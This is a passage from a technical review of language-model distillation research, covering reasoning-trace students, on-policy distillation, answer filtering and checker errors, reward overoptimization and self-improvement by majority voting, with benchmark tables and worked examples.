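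None of these figures measures accuracy. Two answers that differ only in a date can score as almost identical in meaning even though one is wrong. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) proposes separate ratings for style, logical structure and content, but two models can agree on content because both are right, not because one copied the other. *Who Taught You That?* (2025) found that basic text similarity gives practically no clue to which of several candidate teachers trained a student.

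### What remains of the 2023 finding

The warning about evaluation has held up best. People and automated judges can prefer a student that has gained little except format, so a preference score doesn't show that the student matches its teacher. A modest amount of general chat data still probably adds little factual knowledge, and a developer who wants a particular ability should probably collect answers that exercise it. The broader claim that imitation does little for problem solving was based on students of at most 13 billion parameters copying chat logs, and Orca was already evidence against it. Gudibande and colleagues also describe imitation models as "roughly upper-bounded" by their teachers, but none of their students came close enough to ChatGPT on the benchmarks to test that limit.

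## Experiments on copying a stronger model's reasoning

Most of the 2023 students copied finished answers. Later students also trained on reasoning traces. Suppose a question asks how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or by 5. The answer is 47, but a student that sees only "47" gets no hint of how to find it. A reasoning trace might run:

1. There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5, which makes 53.
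2. Wait, 15 is a multiple of both, so this total counts it twice.
3. There are 6 multiples of 15, so the answer is 53 − 6 = 47.

Each step follows from the text before it, so the student can learn the steps one at a time and then apply them to other numbers. For example, 50 + 33 − 16 = 67 of the numbers from 1 to 200 are divisible by 4 or by 6. The trace also contains a mistake and its correction, which a polished solution would leave out.

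Training on traces also makes the student write longer responses, so it uses more computation on every question. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model, R1 used 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem on one set of competition mathematics, while OpenAI's GPT-4o, which does not reason at length, wrote 711. Comparisons of a student before and after such training therefore usually involve unequal amounts of inference computation. But more computation alone is not enough. A majority vote over 64 answers raised GPT-4o's score on AIME 2024's 30 problems only from 9.3% to 13.4%.

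### DeepSeek-R1's students

DeepSeek trained R1 mainly by reinforcement learning on a very large base model. It then used R1 to generate 800,000 training samples and fine-tuned six smaller open models on them, with no reinforcement learning for the students. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved in one attempt. The last row shows a model that DeepSeek trained from the same base as the 32-billion-parameter Qwen student, using only reinforcement learning, for over 10,000 steps.

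| | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | Graduate science (GPQA) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Llama, 70 billion | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
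| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen, 32 billion, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |

All six students fell short of R1 on all four tests, but the largest matched it at 86.7% on AIME 2024 when both used majority voting.

Distillation beat reinforcement learning for the 32-billion-parameter model. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) reports averages over the four tests of 71.6 for distillation and 58.5 for reinforcement learning. It also cites a similar comparison by the French company Mistral in which the difference was much smaller, 60.7 to 58.9. The advantage evidently depends on the teacher and on how well the reinforcement learning works. The scores also don't account for the cost of producing the teacher. DeepSeek concludes that distillation is economical, but that going beyond the current frontier may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement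 learning.

### Training on about a thousand traces

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, tried using far less data. They collected 59,029 questions, had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking answer them, and kept 1,000. To find hard ones, they dropped every question that either of two Qwen models could solve. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the 1,000 traces took 26 minutes on 16 processors and raised its AIME 2024 score from 26.7% to 50.0%. When the researchers stopped the model from ending its reasoning and inserted the word "Wait", its score rose to 56.7%. The teacher scored 60.0%, so the student fell three problems short without the added "Wait" and one short with it.

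The choice of questions mattered a lot. Training on a random 1,000 gave 36.7%, while training on all 59,000 gave 53.3%, which is within the margin of error of the result for the selected 1,000. The correctness of the traces seems to have mattered less, since only 53.6% of the selected traces reached the right answer.

In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same Qwen model on 817 problems, with solutions from people, R1, one of R1's students and several versions of Qwen. The resulting model scored 57.1% on AIME 2024 and 94.8% on MATH-500, below the 79.8% and 97.3% that DeepSeek reports for R1, the strongest of these sources. The researchers selected the 817 problems from an initial pool of tens of millions, using strong reasoning models, including R1, to find ones that even those models often failed. When they trained the same base model on 114,000 R1 traces from a public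 dataset, it reached only 50.2% on AIME 2024.

More traces can still help. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained the same base model on sets of 4,000 to 64,000 R1 traces. With 16,000 traces, its average score on five tests rose from 54.2% to 69.4%, and larger sets raised it further. DeepSeek's own student model of this size, trained on 800,000 samples, still scores well above both s1 and LIMO on AIME 2024.

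Li, Cao and colleagues also report a student that appears to surpass its teacher. After training on 7,000 traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, an early Qwen reasoning model, the student scored 40.0% on AIME 2024 against the teacher's 33.3%. But DeepSeek, Muennighoff and colleagues, and Ye and colleagues report 50.0% for the same teacher. The student also scored lower than QwQ on the three largest of the five tests, so the AIME result is poor evidence that it surpassed its teacher.

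### Choosing a teacher

The strongest reasoner is not always the best teacher. *OpenThoughts* (2025), an open project to find good training data for reasoning models, compared several teachers using the same sampling settings. Students of QwQ-32B, the successor to the preview model, beat students of R1 by 1.9 points in programming and 2.6 in mathematics. Yet R1 itself scores higher than QwQ-32B on several tests, including GPQA by 8 points and JEEBench, a set of problems from an Indian entrance exam, by 23. The project's final 7-billion-parameter student still fell well short of QwQ-32B.

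Small students may need easier material. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) found that students with up to 3 billion parameters often did better with short traces, or with traces from a smaller teacher, than with long traces from a strong reasoner. Mixing easier and harder traces worked better than using either alone. This is a version of the capacity gap for students trained on generated text.

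DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student learned from R1's long traces and still beat GPT-4o on both mathematics tests, which seems to contradict this finding. But it trained on 800,000 samples, while the experiments on small students used several thousand problems. Small models may therefore be able to learn from long traces, but slowly. Simpler traces might have worked even better, but DeepSeek did not train the same student on them.

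### Whether traces add abilities or draw them out

Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that their model had already learned to reason in pretraining and that the 1,000 traces merely activated this ability. Ye and colleagues turn the idea into a general hypothesis, and *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) restates it. The alternative is that students learn new methods from the traces. If traces only draw out existing abilities, a student is limited by its own pretraining, and a better teacher cannot raise that limit.

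Li, Cao and colleagues damaged reasoning traces to test what student models learn from them. They started with 4,618 correct traces from QwQ-32B-Preview and trained copies of one 32-billion-parameter model on different versions of the traces. They averaged each copy's scores over four mathematics tests.

| Training traces | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 56.7% |
| Correct traces | 66.3% |
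| Traces with wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| Sentences with words such as "wait" removed | 63.0% |
| Reasoning steps in random order | 56.1% |
| Reasoning steps deleted, final write-up kept | 49.5% |

The paper concludes that the structure of a trace is critical and that the content of its steps has minimal impact. The first claim is well supported. Shuffling the steps removed the whole benefit of training on the traces, and deleting them made the student perform worse than the base model, even though a full written solution remained.

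The second half is overstated. Correct traces raised the score by 9.6 points, while traces with wrong answers raised it by 6.4, a third less. A trace with a wrong answer can also contain many correct steps before the mistake.

Exact imitation can explain the result with random digits. When 70% of digits are replaced at random, the correct digit still appears 37% of the time and each wrong digit only 7%, so a student that gives its most probable digit will usually be right. When all the digits are random, no digit is favoured, and the student learns to write nonsense. The student's tolerance of scattered errors therefore does not show that it ignores content.

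Deliberate changes to the traces do much more harm. Ma and colleagues had a language model rewrite traces to make them less useful for training, so that competitors would find it harder to copy the teacher. The rewritten traces kept their correct final answers, but training on them reduced students' accuracy by up to 61.3%, with larger drops for stronger students.

Pretraining matters a great deal when a student trains on few traces. Ye and colleagues gave their 817 examples to an older Qwen model with the same size and architecture but weaker pretraining in mathematics and programming. It reached 10.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 57.1% for the newer model, so the examples evidently could not make up for the older model's weaker pretraining. DeepSeek's students also improved steadily with size, but this is less informative about pretraining because larger models both start with more knowledge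 and learn more from the same data.

Recent base models may already have been trained on reasoning traces from the web, in which case the thousand examples would only bring out what they learned from that earlier distillation. To address this, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning, with no teacher, to Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out before the first public reasoning model. The resulting model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the standard instruction-tuned version. Models can therefore develop at least some of the ability to reason at length without traces to copy.

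Transfer to other subjects also supports the view that traces draw out existing abilities. The LIMO examples covered only mathematics and included no Chinese problems, but the student's score rose from 48.0% to 66.7% on GPQA and from 48.2% to 73.4% on mathematics questions from Chinese graduate entrance exams. It cannot have learned chemistry or Chinese from the examples, so it must have become better at using what it knew, partly by writing longer answers. Such transfer does not always happen, since the same base model's GPQA score fell to 42.9% after training on the 114,000 R1 traces.

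The best evidence that a stronger model's reasoning traces teach a student something new comes from giving models many attempts at each problem. If the student has only become more reliable, its base model should solve the same problems at least occasionally. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) compared base models, models trained by reinforcement learning and a distilled student of R1 on pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts. The reinforcement-trained models did better than their base models with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when given enough attempts. The distilled student stayed above its base throughout, which suggests that it had learned to solve problems the base could not.

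This comparison has weaknesses too. The student wrote longer answers, so it used more computation per attempt, and with hundreds of attempts a model sometimes guesses the right number. In *Solving Without Stopping*, distillation improved pass@1 more than twice as much as pass@k, so much of the gain was in reliability, but the student also solved some problems it had not solved before distillation.

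The two views are compatible if we account for the amount of data. A model can learn from a thousand traces to work at length, check itself and backtrack, but those traces contain too little mathematics to explain a jump of 20 or 40 points. Hundreds of thousands of traces contain a lot of mathematics, and a student very likely learns some of it.

### Compounding error and on-policy distillation

All these students trained on text they hadn't written themselves, which leaves them unprepared for their own mistakes. If a student has a 0.1% chance of making a mistake at each token, it has about a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 tokens without one, and each mistake makes further ones more likely. Traces that include backtracking help, but they show how to recover from the teacher's mistakes, and a weaker student makes different ones.

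On-policy distillation addresses this by training the student on its own text. Agarwal and colleagues (2023) developed the method for language models in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* and tested it on summarization, translation and arithmetic. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company Alibaba, made the case for its efficiency. Starting from an 8-billion-parameter student that had already trained on teacher-written text, Alibaba's researchers compared it with reinforcement learning:

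| | AIME 2024, one attempt | AIME 2024, 64 attempts | Processor hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 55.0% | 90.0% | |
| After reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 90.0% | 17,920 |
| After on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 93.3% | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation produced a better student with a tenth of the computation, not counting the teacher's training. The student still scored below its teachers, larger Qwen3 models that score above 80%. Alibaba's researchers also take the result with 64 attempts as evidence that distillation expands what a student can solve, but the difference is a single problem. Thinking Machines Lab repeated the approach and raised a student of the same size from 60% to 70% on AIME 2024, which was also below its teacher's score.

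Later experiments show how much the result depends on the pairing of teacher and student. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. OPD*, and Fang, Zhong and colleagues both ran plain on-policy distillation as a baseline for their own methods. The scores below are averages over five mathematics tests for *Dr. OPD* and six for Fang, Zhong and colleagues, so they are comparable only within a row.

| Student | Teacher | Student before | Student after | Teacher |
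|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion (Wang) | 4 billion | 22.6 | 25.3 | 34.1 |
| 1.7 billion (Fang) | Newer 4 billion | 25.0 | 42.9 | 62.0 |
| 1.7 billion (Fang) | 30 billion | 25.0 | 43.2 | 73.8 |
| 4 billion, pretrained only (Wang) | Same model after reinforcement learning | 18.9 | 33.0 | 34.1 |
| 4 billion (Wang) | Same model after reinforcement learning | 34.1 | 55.6 | 55.2 |

The small students fell far short, and replacing a teacher that scored 62.0 with one that scored 73.8 gained only 0.3 points. The students that started from the same model as their teacher came close to it or matched it. The last student's lead of 0.4 points is too small to count as surpassing the teacher, especially as Wang and colleagues picked each student's best checkpoint using the test scores themselves. (Their own method, which also uses rewards for correct answers, did produce students that beat their teachers.)

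Part of the problem is that much of the training on the teacher's scores goes into making the student sound like its teacher. Fang, Zhong and colleagues found that the average gap between teacher and student was 3.5 times as large on style tokens, such as connecting phrases and formatting, as on mathematical tokens.

Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, found an even clearer failure. They tried two teachers for a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. The first teacher was the same model after further reinforcement learning, and the student closed more than 80% of the gap to it. The second was DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model, also distilled from R1. It scored slightly higher than the first teacher, but the student did not improve when trained on it.

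They then reversed the roles and used the reinforcement-trained 1.5-billion-parameter model as the student. Distilling from its earlier version erased all its gains from reinforcement learning. Distilling from the 7-billion-parameter model had almost exactly the same effect, even though this teacher scored higher than the student. Their explanation is that two models trained on the same data make much the same predictions when they continue the student's text, whatever their benchmark scores. A teacher needs to have learned something the student has not, and to reason similarly enough for the student to follow.

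Long answers also cause difficulty because the student's text drifts away from anything the teacher would have written, which makes the teacher's scores less reliable. Li, Zuo and colleagues had the teacher take over from the student partway through an answer. Taking over after 1,000 tokens raised accuracy by 37 percentage points, but taking over after 16,000 raised it by only 2. Training worked best when they capped answers at 3,000 to 7,000 tokens and became unstable at 10,000 and above. On-policy distillation therefore spares the student from unfamiliar text partly by having the teacher score text that is unfamiliar to it. With a different student and teacher, fine-tuning the student on 200,000 teacher-written answers before on-policy distillation led to a better final result, so the two kinds of distillation work well in sequence.

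In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a teacher's advantage a student can gain at individual tokens. Their 1.7-billion-parameter student solved 28.4% of a set of mathematics problems, and their 4-billion-parameter teacher solved 76.9%. The two models' top choices for the next token differed at only about 14% of positions. When the researchers let the student write but substituted the teacher's choice at most of these positions, about 408 times per answer, accuracy rose to 74.5% without any change to the student's parameters. In most of the disagreements, the teacher's choice was the student's second or third, which fits the view that the student has much of the needed ability but does not use it reliably.

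After on-policy distillation, the student agreed with its teacher at only about 35.5% of the original points of disagreement, and new disagreements appeared elsewhere, equal to 12.9% of the original number. Across several pairs of models, closer agreement did not reliably bring higher accuracy. Some corrections matter far more than others. With roughly 25 substitutions per answer, accuracy was 18 percentage points higher when the substitutions were made where the two models' predictions differed most than when they were made at random points of disagreement.

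## Experiments that filter or score the training data

On-policy distillation moves the student towards its teacher at every token, even when the teacher is wrong. If developers can check answers, they can do better by filtering out bad examples or by using the check as a reward that changes how the student learns from each example.

### What a filter adds

Suppose a teacher answers 40% of questions correctly, and a checker accepts 95% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones. Of 1,000 answers, the checker keeps 380 of the 400 right ones and 60 of the 600 wrong ones, so 86% of the 440 kept answers are right. The improvement comes from the checker, because the teacher's output doesn't show which answers to keep.

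How much the student gains depends on how the teacher's successes are spread across questions. If the teacher has a 40% chance of solving each question, a student that reproduces the kept answers exactly scores 86% at temperature one. If the teacher instead always solves the same 40% of the questions and never the rest, the kept data is still 86% correct, but it contains no correct solutions to the other questions, so the student can improve on those only by generalizing.

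Extra attempts help with problems that the teacher rarely solves, but not with problems it can never solve. A teacher with a 1% success rate on a problem has a 63% chance of producing at least one correct solution in 100 attempts.

The data that passes the filter also leans towards easy problems. If the teacher solves half the problems 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, even a perfect checker leaves nine solutions to easy problems for every solution to a hard one. Developers can reduce the imbalance by sampling hard problems more often or capping the number of solutions kept per problem.

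A check on the final answer can also accept bad reasoning. Suppose a model reasons soundly on 40% of a set of yes/no questions and guesses on the rest. Half the guesses are right, so 30 of every 70 accepted traces are lucky guesses. With five options per question, the share would be 12 of every 52.

### Early students trained on filtered data

West, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2021), in *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation*, used a filter to distil commonsense knowledge from GPT-3, OpenAI's largest language model at the time. GPT-3 wrote 165,000 everyday events, such as "X starts running", and then inferences about their causes and effects. Removing duplicates left about 6.5 million statements. People judged roughly 10,000 of them, and the researchers trained a classifier, the critic, on those judgements. The filtered distribution is

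p_kept(statement) ∝ p_GPT-3(statement) × A(statement)

where A is 1 if the critic accepts the statement and 0 if it does not. The student was a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters.

Human raters accepted about 73% of GPT-3's inferences, 78% of those from a student trained on unfiltered data, and nearly 88% of those from a student trained on the most strictly filtered data. Filtering therefore accounts for about two thirds of the best student's lead over GPT-3. The rest may come from specialization, since the student was trained on millions of examples of one task, while GPT-3 had only ten in its prompt. West and colleagues describe the student as 100 times smaller than its teacher, but they are comparing it with the largest GPT-3, which generated only the events. A smaller and cheaper version generated the inferences.

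A model can also be its own teacher if something else checks its answers. In *STaR* (2022), Zelikman and colleagues repeated the following steps with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters:

1. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer to each training question.
2. An answer key removes the traces with wrong answers.
3. For each question it missed, the model sees the correct answer as a hint and tries to write reasoning that leads to it.
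4. The researchers fine-tune the model on the successful traces from both rounds.

The resulting model scored 72.5% on a test of commonsense questions, and 68.8% without the hints. The same model fine-tuned to answer directly scored 60.0%, and a GPT-3 model about 30 times larger, fine-tuned in the same way, scored 73.0%. On school mathematics, the resulting model scored only 10.7%, up from 5.8% with direct answers, and less than 30% of the training problems ever yielded a usable trace.

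*STaR* also reports that its method failed with GPT-2 even on arithmetic, because the model solved too few problems at the start. It found too that the filter lets through a lot of poor reasoning on yes/no questions. *EpiCaR* (2026) adds that this kind of training often damages calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) scaled up the approach at Google DeepMind in *Beyond Human Data*, calling it ReST-EM. Their model wrote 32 solutions to each mathematics problem, and they kept at most ten correct ones so that easy problems would not dominate. They then fine-tuned the original model on the kept solutions, used the improved model to write new ones, and repeated the process. The largest version of Google's PaLM 2 improved from about 34% to about 42% on competition mathematics, a larger gain than it got from fine-tuning on human-written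 solutions. In programming, nearly all the gain came in the first round, and further rounds made the model worse.

If a filter removes most wrong answers, a small teacher that makes many attempts may be more useful than a large one that makes few. Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better* with two of Google's Gemma 2 models, which have 9 and 27 billion parameters. The smaller model can write three solutions with the compute the larger one needs for one. Suppose the larger model solves a problem 30% of the time and the smaller one 15%. Three attempts by the smaller model then have a 39% chance of producing at least one correct solution, compared with the larger model's 30% for one attempt. If the smaller model's success rate were 5%, that chance would be only 14%.

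With the same amount of compute, the smaller teacher solved 11% more of the competition mathematics problems at least once and produced 86% more distinct correct solutions per problem, but faulty reasoning behind a correct answer was also 7% more common. A 7-billion-parameter student trained on the smaller teacher's data scored about 6% higher, in relative terms, than one trained on the larger teacher's. Even the larger teacher, a 27-billion-parameter model, improved more when trained on the smaller teacher's solutions than on its own. These results compare students with each other, so they show which teacher produces better training data for a given amount of compute, but not whether a student surpassed its teacher.

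### Adding a reward to on-policy distillation

Reinforcement learning from checked answers has much the same limitation as filtering, because the student learns only from successes it can already produce, as *Residual Advantage* (2026) notes. A teacher can provide alternatives at every token, but these may not help that particular student. *Reward-Aligned Reweighting for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) proves that a small step towards the teacher lowers the student's expected reward whenever the teacher tends to favour tokens from which the student is less likely to succeed.

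For example, suppose a student can try a problem by brute force, which works for it 60% of the time, or by an elegant method, which works for it only 20% of the time. If it picks the elegant method 30% of the time, it solves the problem 48% of the time. A stronger teacher that can finish the elegant method picks it 90% of the time. If the student copies that preference without gaining the teacher's skill, its success rate falls to 24%.

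*Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation* (2026) drops an answer from training if it is correct but the teacher assigns it a low probability, or if it is wrong but the teacher assigns it a high one. *When Teacher Guidance Misleads* (2026) uses a similar filter based on the teacher's average score per token.

Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward*, apply the idea to single tokens. One version compares several attempts at each problem. When an attempt earns an above-average reward, the student learns only from tokens to which the teacher gives a higher probability than the student does, and training makes those tokens more probable. When the reward is below average, the student learns only from tokens to which the teacher gives a lower probability, and training makes them less probable. The teacher also determines the size of each update. In a simpler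 version based on right and wrong answers, the rule discarded 40–50% of tokens. Reversing it, so that the student learned only from the discarded tokens, cut the average score from 49.1 to 44.6.

*Verify Before You Distill* (AllSpark Team, 2026) checks the teacher instead of the student. The teacher attempts each problem three times. If at least two attempts are right, the student learns from the teacher's token scores. Otherwise, the student learns only from the rewards for its own attempts.

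Shi, Ermon and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable On-Policy Distillation*, adjust the target instead. The student writes four answers to a problem, and the method computes the correlation c between their rewards and how much more strongly the teacher prefers each answer than the original student does. It then shifts the target as Yang and colleagues did, but with a strength of 0.25 × c instead of a fixed 0.25. The target moves beyond the teacher if the teacher prefers the correct answers, and back towards the original student if it prefers the wrong ones. About 65% of the time, all four answers were right or all were wrong, so the correlation could not be computed and the method used a fixed extrapolation.

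### A small student that passed a larger teacher

Wang and colleagues weight each of the teacher's corrections by its likely effect on the reward:

1. The student writes eight answers to each problem, and a checker marks them.
2. From the marks, the method estimates which change to the student's parameters would make correct answers more likely.
3. For each token, it computes the parameter change that the teacher's score calls for.
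4. It multiplies the two changes together as vectors. The result, the token's credit, is positive if following the teacher there should raise the reward.
5. The token gets the weight 1 + 0.4 × credit / typical credit, limited to between 0.001 and 3.
6. The student takes one step of distillation with these weights.

A token with a typical positive credit therefore counts 1.4 times as much as in plain distillation, and a token with a typical negative credit counts 0.6 times as much.

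With this method, a 1.7-billion-parameter student averaged 35.0% on five mathematics tests, compared with 34.1% for its 4-billion-parameter teacher. Plain on-policy distillation had left the student almost nine points behind the teacher. The student still trailed its teacher in programming, 48.4% to 52.7%. A student of the same size that had only been pretrained reached 18.6% in mathematics.

The mathematics result is fragile for reasons beyond the choice of checkpoints by test score. The researchers tried five values for the constant, and all except 0.4 produced scores below the teacher's, between 27.8% and 33.1%. The experiment also switched off the teacher's thinking mode, which lets Qwen3 models reason at length before answering, so the student surpassed only a restricted version of its teacher. That version scored 22.5% on AIME 2024, whereas Alibaba reports 73.8% for the same model with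 thinking on.

### Dividing the credit between teacher and reward

The contributions are easier to separate when the teacher is the student's starting model after further reinforcement learning. The table shows average mathematics scores for 4-billion-parameter students in four such experiments. Scores are comparable only within a column.

| | Lin and colleagues | *Verify Before You Distill* | Shi and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
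|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student before | 42.0 | 48.8 | 36.0 | 34.1 |
| Trained on rewards only | 44.8 | | | |
| Trained on the teacher only | 48.4 | 62.2 | 64.7 | 55.6 |
| Trained on both | 49.4 | 64.7 | 66.4 | 57.8 |
| Teacher | 50.4 | 63.9 | 64.2 | 55.2 |

The teacher alone accounts for 84% to 95% of each student's total gain. The reward adds only one to three points, but those points make up most or all of the student's lead in the three experiments where it beats the teacher. In *Verify Before You Distill*, ignoring the teacher on problems where it is unreliable adds 1.3 of the 2.5 points, and using rewards on those problems adds the rest. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, a fixed extrapolation that ignores the reward scores 65.3, so the reward contributes about 1.1 points.

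The division is less clear than it looks in the table, because these teachers got their advantage from training with rewards. Distillation passes the results of the teacher's reinforcement learning to the student, and the new reward adds a small gain of the same kind. When Shi and colleagues used the same teacher with a 1.7-billion-parameter student, the student scored 53.3, far below the teacher's 64.2.

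Fang, Zhong and colleagues used no new reward to train the 8-billion-parameter student that beat its 30-billion-parameter teacher by 76.1% to 73.8%. Their method scores the student's tokens in four steps:

1. It measures how much more probable each token is under the current student than under the student's pretrained-only version.
2. It measures how much more probable the token is under the teacher than under the student.
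3. It adjusts both numbers for the average over alternative tokens.
4. If the two have the same sign, the first becomes the token's score. Otherwise the score is zero.

If the first number is 0.8 and the second is 0.1, the score is 0.8. If the second is −0.1, the score is zero. The teacher therefore filters habits the student already has, and the size of the teacher's preference does not affect the score.

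In a test with a smaller student and teacher, the full method scored 52.6%, compared with 42.9% for plain on-policy distillation. Without the teacher's veto, the student's answers shrank to 13 tokens or fewer and it scored zero. Measuring the habits once at the start, instead of updating them, gave a score of 34.5%.

The 8-billion-parameter student's lead was an exception. In the other four pairings of teacher and student, the student's average stayed below the teacher's. With plain distillation, the 8-billion-parameter student scored 65.7%. Its teacher is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters on each token, so the student does more computation per token. The student had also learned to reason at length before the experiment, because Alibaba distilled its smaller Qwen3 models from larger ones. Some of the habits the method strengthened probably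 came from those larger models.

Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?*, question whether the teacher's knowledge matters in such experiments at all. They took a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with thinking off and applied the same fixed penalty to the least probable 20% of the tokens it wrote, with no teacher and no answer key. The model improved about as much as it did with on-policy distillation. A refined version, with larger penalties where the model was more uncertain, did much better. These are averages over three mathematics competitions:

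| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original model, thinking off | 9.6% |
| After on-policy distillation | 22.2% |
| After training on rewards only | 24.8% |
| After the refined penalty | 35.8% |
| Original model, thinking on | 35.2% |

Distillation and rewards both left the model well below what it could already do with thinking turned on. Much of the improvement in experiments of this kind may therefore come from relearning to write long answers rather than learning new mathematics. This explanation is incomplete, because the fixed penalty matched a 4-billion-parameter teacher on one small student. Other signals without a teacher can fail completely, as happened with the students that gave 13-token answers.

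### When the filter makes mistakes

A checker's errors do the most damage on hard problems. Take the checker from the first example, which accepts 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones:

| Teacher's accuracy on a problem | Share of kept answers that are right |
|---|---|
| 80% | 97% |
| 40% | 86% |
| 10% | 51% |
| 1% | 9% |

Drawing more samples for a hard problem produces more examples but does not change these shares. A developer who tries to correct the bias towards easy problems this way may therefore fill the training set with errors.

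Unit tests can pass many wrong programs. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, manually checked programs that had passed every test. They found that 60% were wrong on APPS, the dataset that ReST-EM later used for programming, and 30% on HumanEval. Adding many more tests to their own dataset reduced the rate to 4%. They had sampled up to 10,000 programs per problem, which gives wrong programs many chances to pass, so the rate in ordinary training data may be lower. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, found a lower but still substantial rate. When they used about 80 times as many tests, GPT-4's score on HumanEval fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, so roughly one in seven of the programs that had passed was wrong.

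The teacher is a poor substitute for a checker. Ding and Zhang compared the teacher's scores for a student's final answers with the answer key. A 4-billion-parameter teacher gave negative scores to 20.4% of correct answers and positive scores to 40.8% of wrong ones. If 40% of the answers in a set were correct, keeping only those it scored positively would raise that share to only 57%. A 235-billion-parameter teacher gave negative scores to 97.8% of correct answers and 96.6% of wrong ones. Filtering the same set with its scores would lower the share to about 30%.

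The teacher's confidence is no more dependable. *Verify Before You Distill* found that on problems the teacher got right less than half the time, its most confident answer was wrong 61% of the time in mathematics and 84% in programming. Checking three of the teacher's attempts against an answer key works better but is still imprecise. A teacher that is right 40% of the time on a problem has a 35% chance of getting at least two of three attempts right and passing as reliable.

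Harder selection can make matters worse when the checker gives a score instead of a yes or no. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton had one model stand in for human judgement and trained smaller models to predict its scores. They then picked the best of n answers according to a smaller model. The true quality of the chosen answer followed

quality gain = d × (a − b × d), where d = √(log n − (n − 1)/n)

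and a and b are positive constants. Quality rises at first and then falls, because the highest scores increasingly go to answers that the smaller model overrates. A student trained on such answers would learn to produce them. The same danger applies when developers rely on filters to prevent model collapse.

A stricter filter can also discard too much. In *Verify Before You Distill*, the student scored 58.0% on one mathematics competition when the teacher had to solve each problem in at least three of five attempts, but only 52.0% when it had to succeed in all five. Without a filter, the student scored 54.3%. Filtering may hardly matter for long reasoning traces. *OpenThoughts* tried several ways of removing traces with wrong answers, and none produced a significant improvement. Removing a trace with a wrong answer also removes its sound steps, and the trace may be one of the few examples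 from a hard problem.

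## Experiments that train extra computation into a single answer

Even without an answer key, developers can train a student to immediately give the answers that its teacher reaches through long reasoning, search or many attempts. The teacher and student are often the same model. Most students trained this way score higher than the teacher does when it answers quickly, and some also score higher than the teacher does when it uses the slower method.

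The idea comes from games. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) introduced expert iteration for the board game Hex. A slow search looks ahead through possible moves, a neural network learns to imitate its choices, and the improved network guides the next search. In the same year, Silver and colleagues used a similar loop to train DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go entirely by playing itself. The student, its network without search, reached a rating of 3,055, far below the 5,185 of its slower teacher, the full system. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed a version, also known as iterated distillation and amplification, for tasks with no score to maximise. It builds answers to hard questions out of answers to easier ones. In the variant that *An overview of 11 proposals for building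 safe advanced AI* (2020) calls imitative amplification, a person answers questions with the model's help, the model trains to imitate those answers, and the cycle repeats.

### Training on the majority answer

The simplest slow method is to take a vote among many samples from one model. Suppose that on half of a set of questions, the model is right in 55% of its samples. On the other half it is right in 30%, while one particular wrong answer takes 50% and the rest are scattered. A student that copies the result of a large vote always gives the most common answer:

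| | Easier half | Harder half | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, one sample | 55% | 30% | 42.5% |
| Student, one sample | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Model, at least one success in ten samples | over 99.9% | 97% | 99% |
| Student, at least one success in ten samples | 100% | 0% | 50% |

The student gains 7.5 points on a single answer, but it can no longer solve any of the harder half. Further rounds of voting cannot help because the right answers no longer appear among its samples.

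Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* with PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. The model wrote 32 reasoning traces for each training question, and the researchers fine-tuned it on every trace that led to the most common answer, whether or not that answer was correct. The table gives the percentage of test questions the model answered correctly before and after training.

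| | One answer, before | Vote, before | One answer, after | Vote, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 56.5 | 74.4 | 73.5 | 82.1 |
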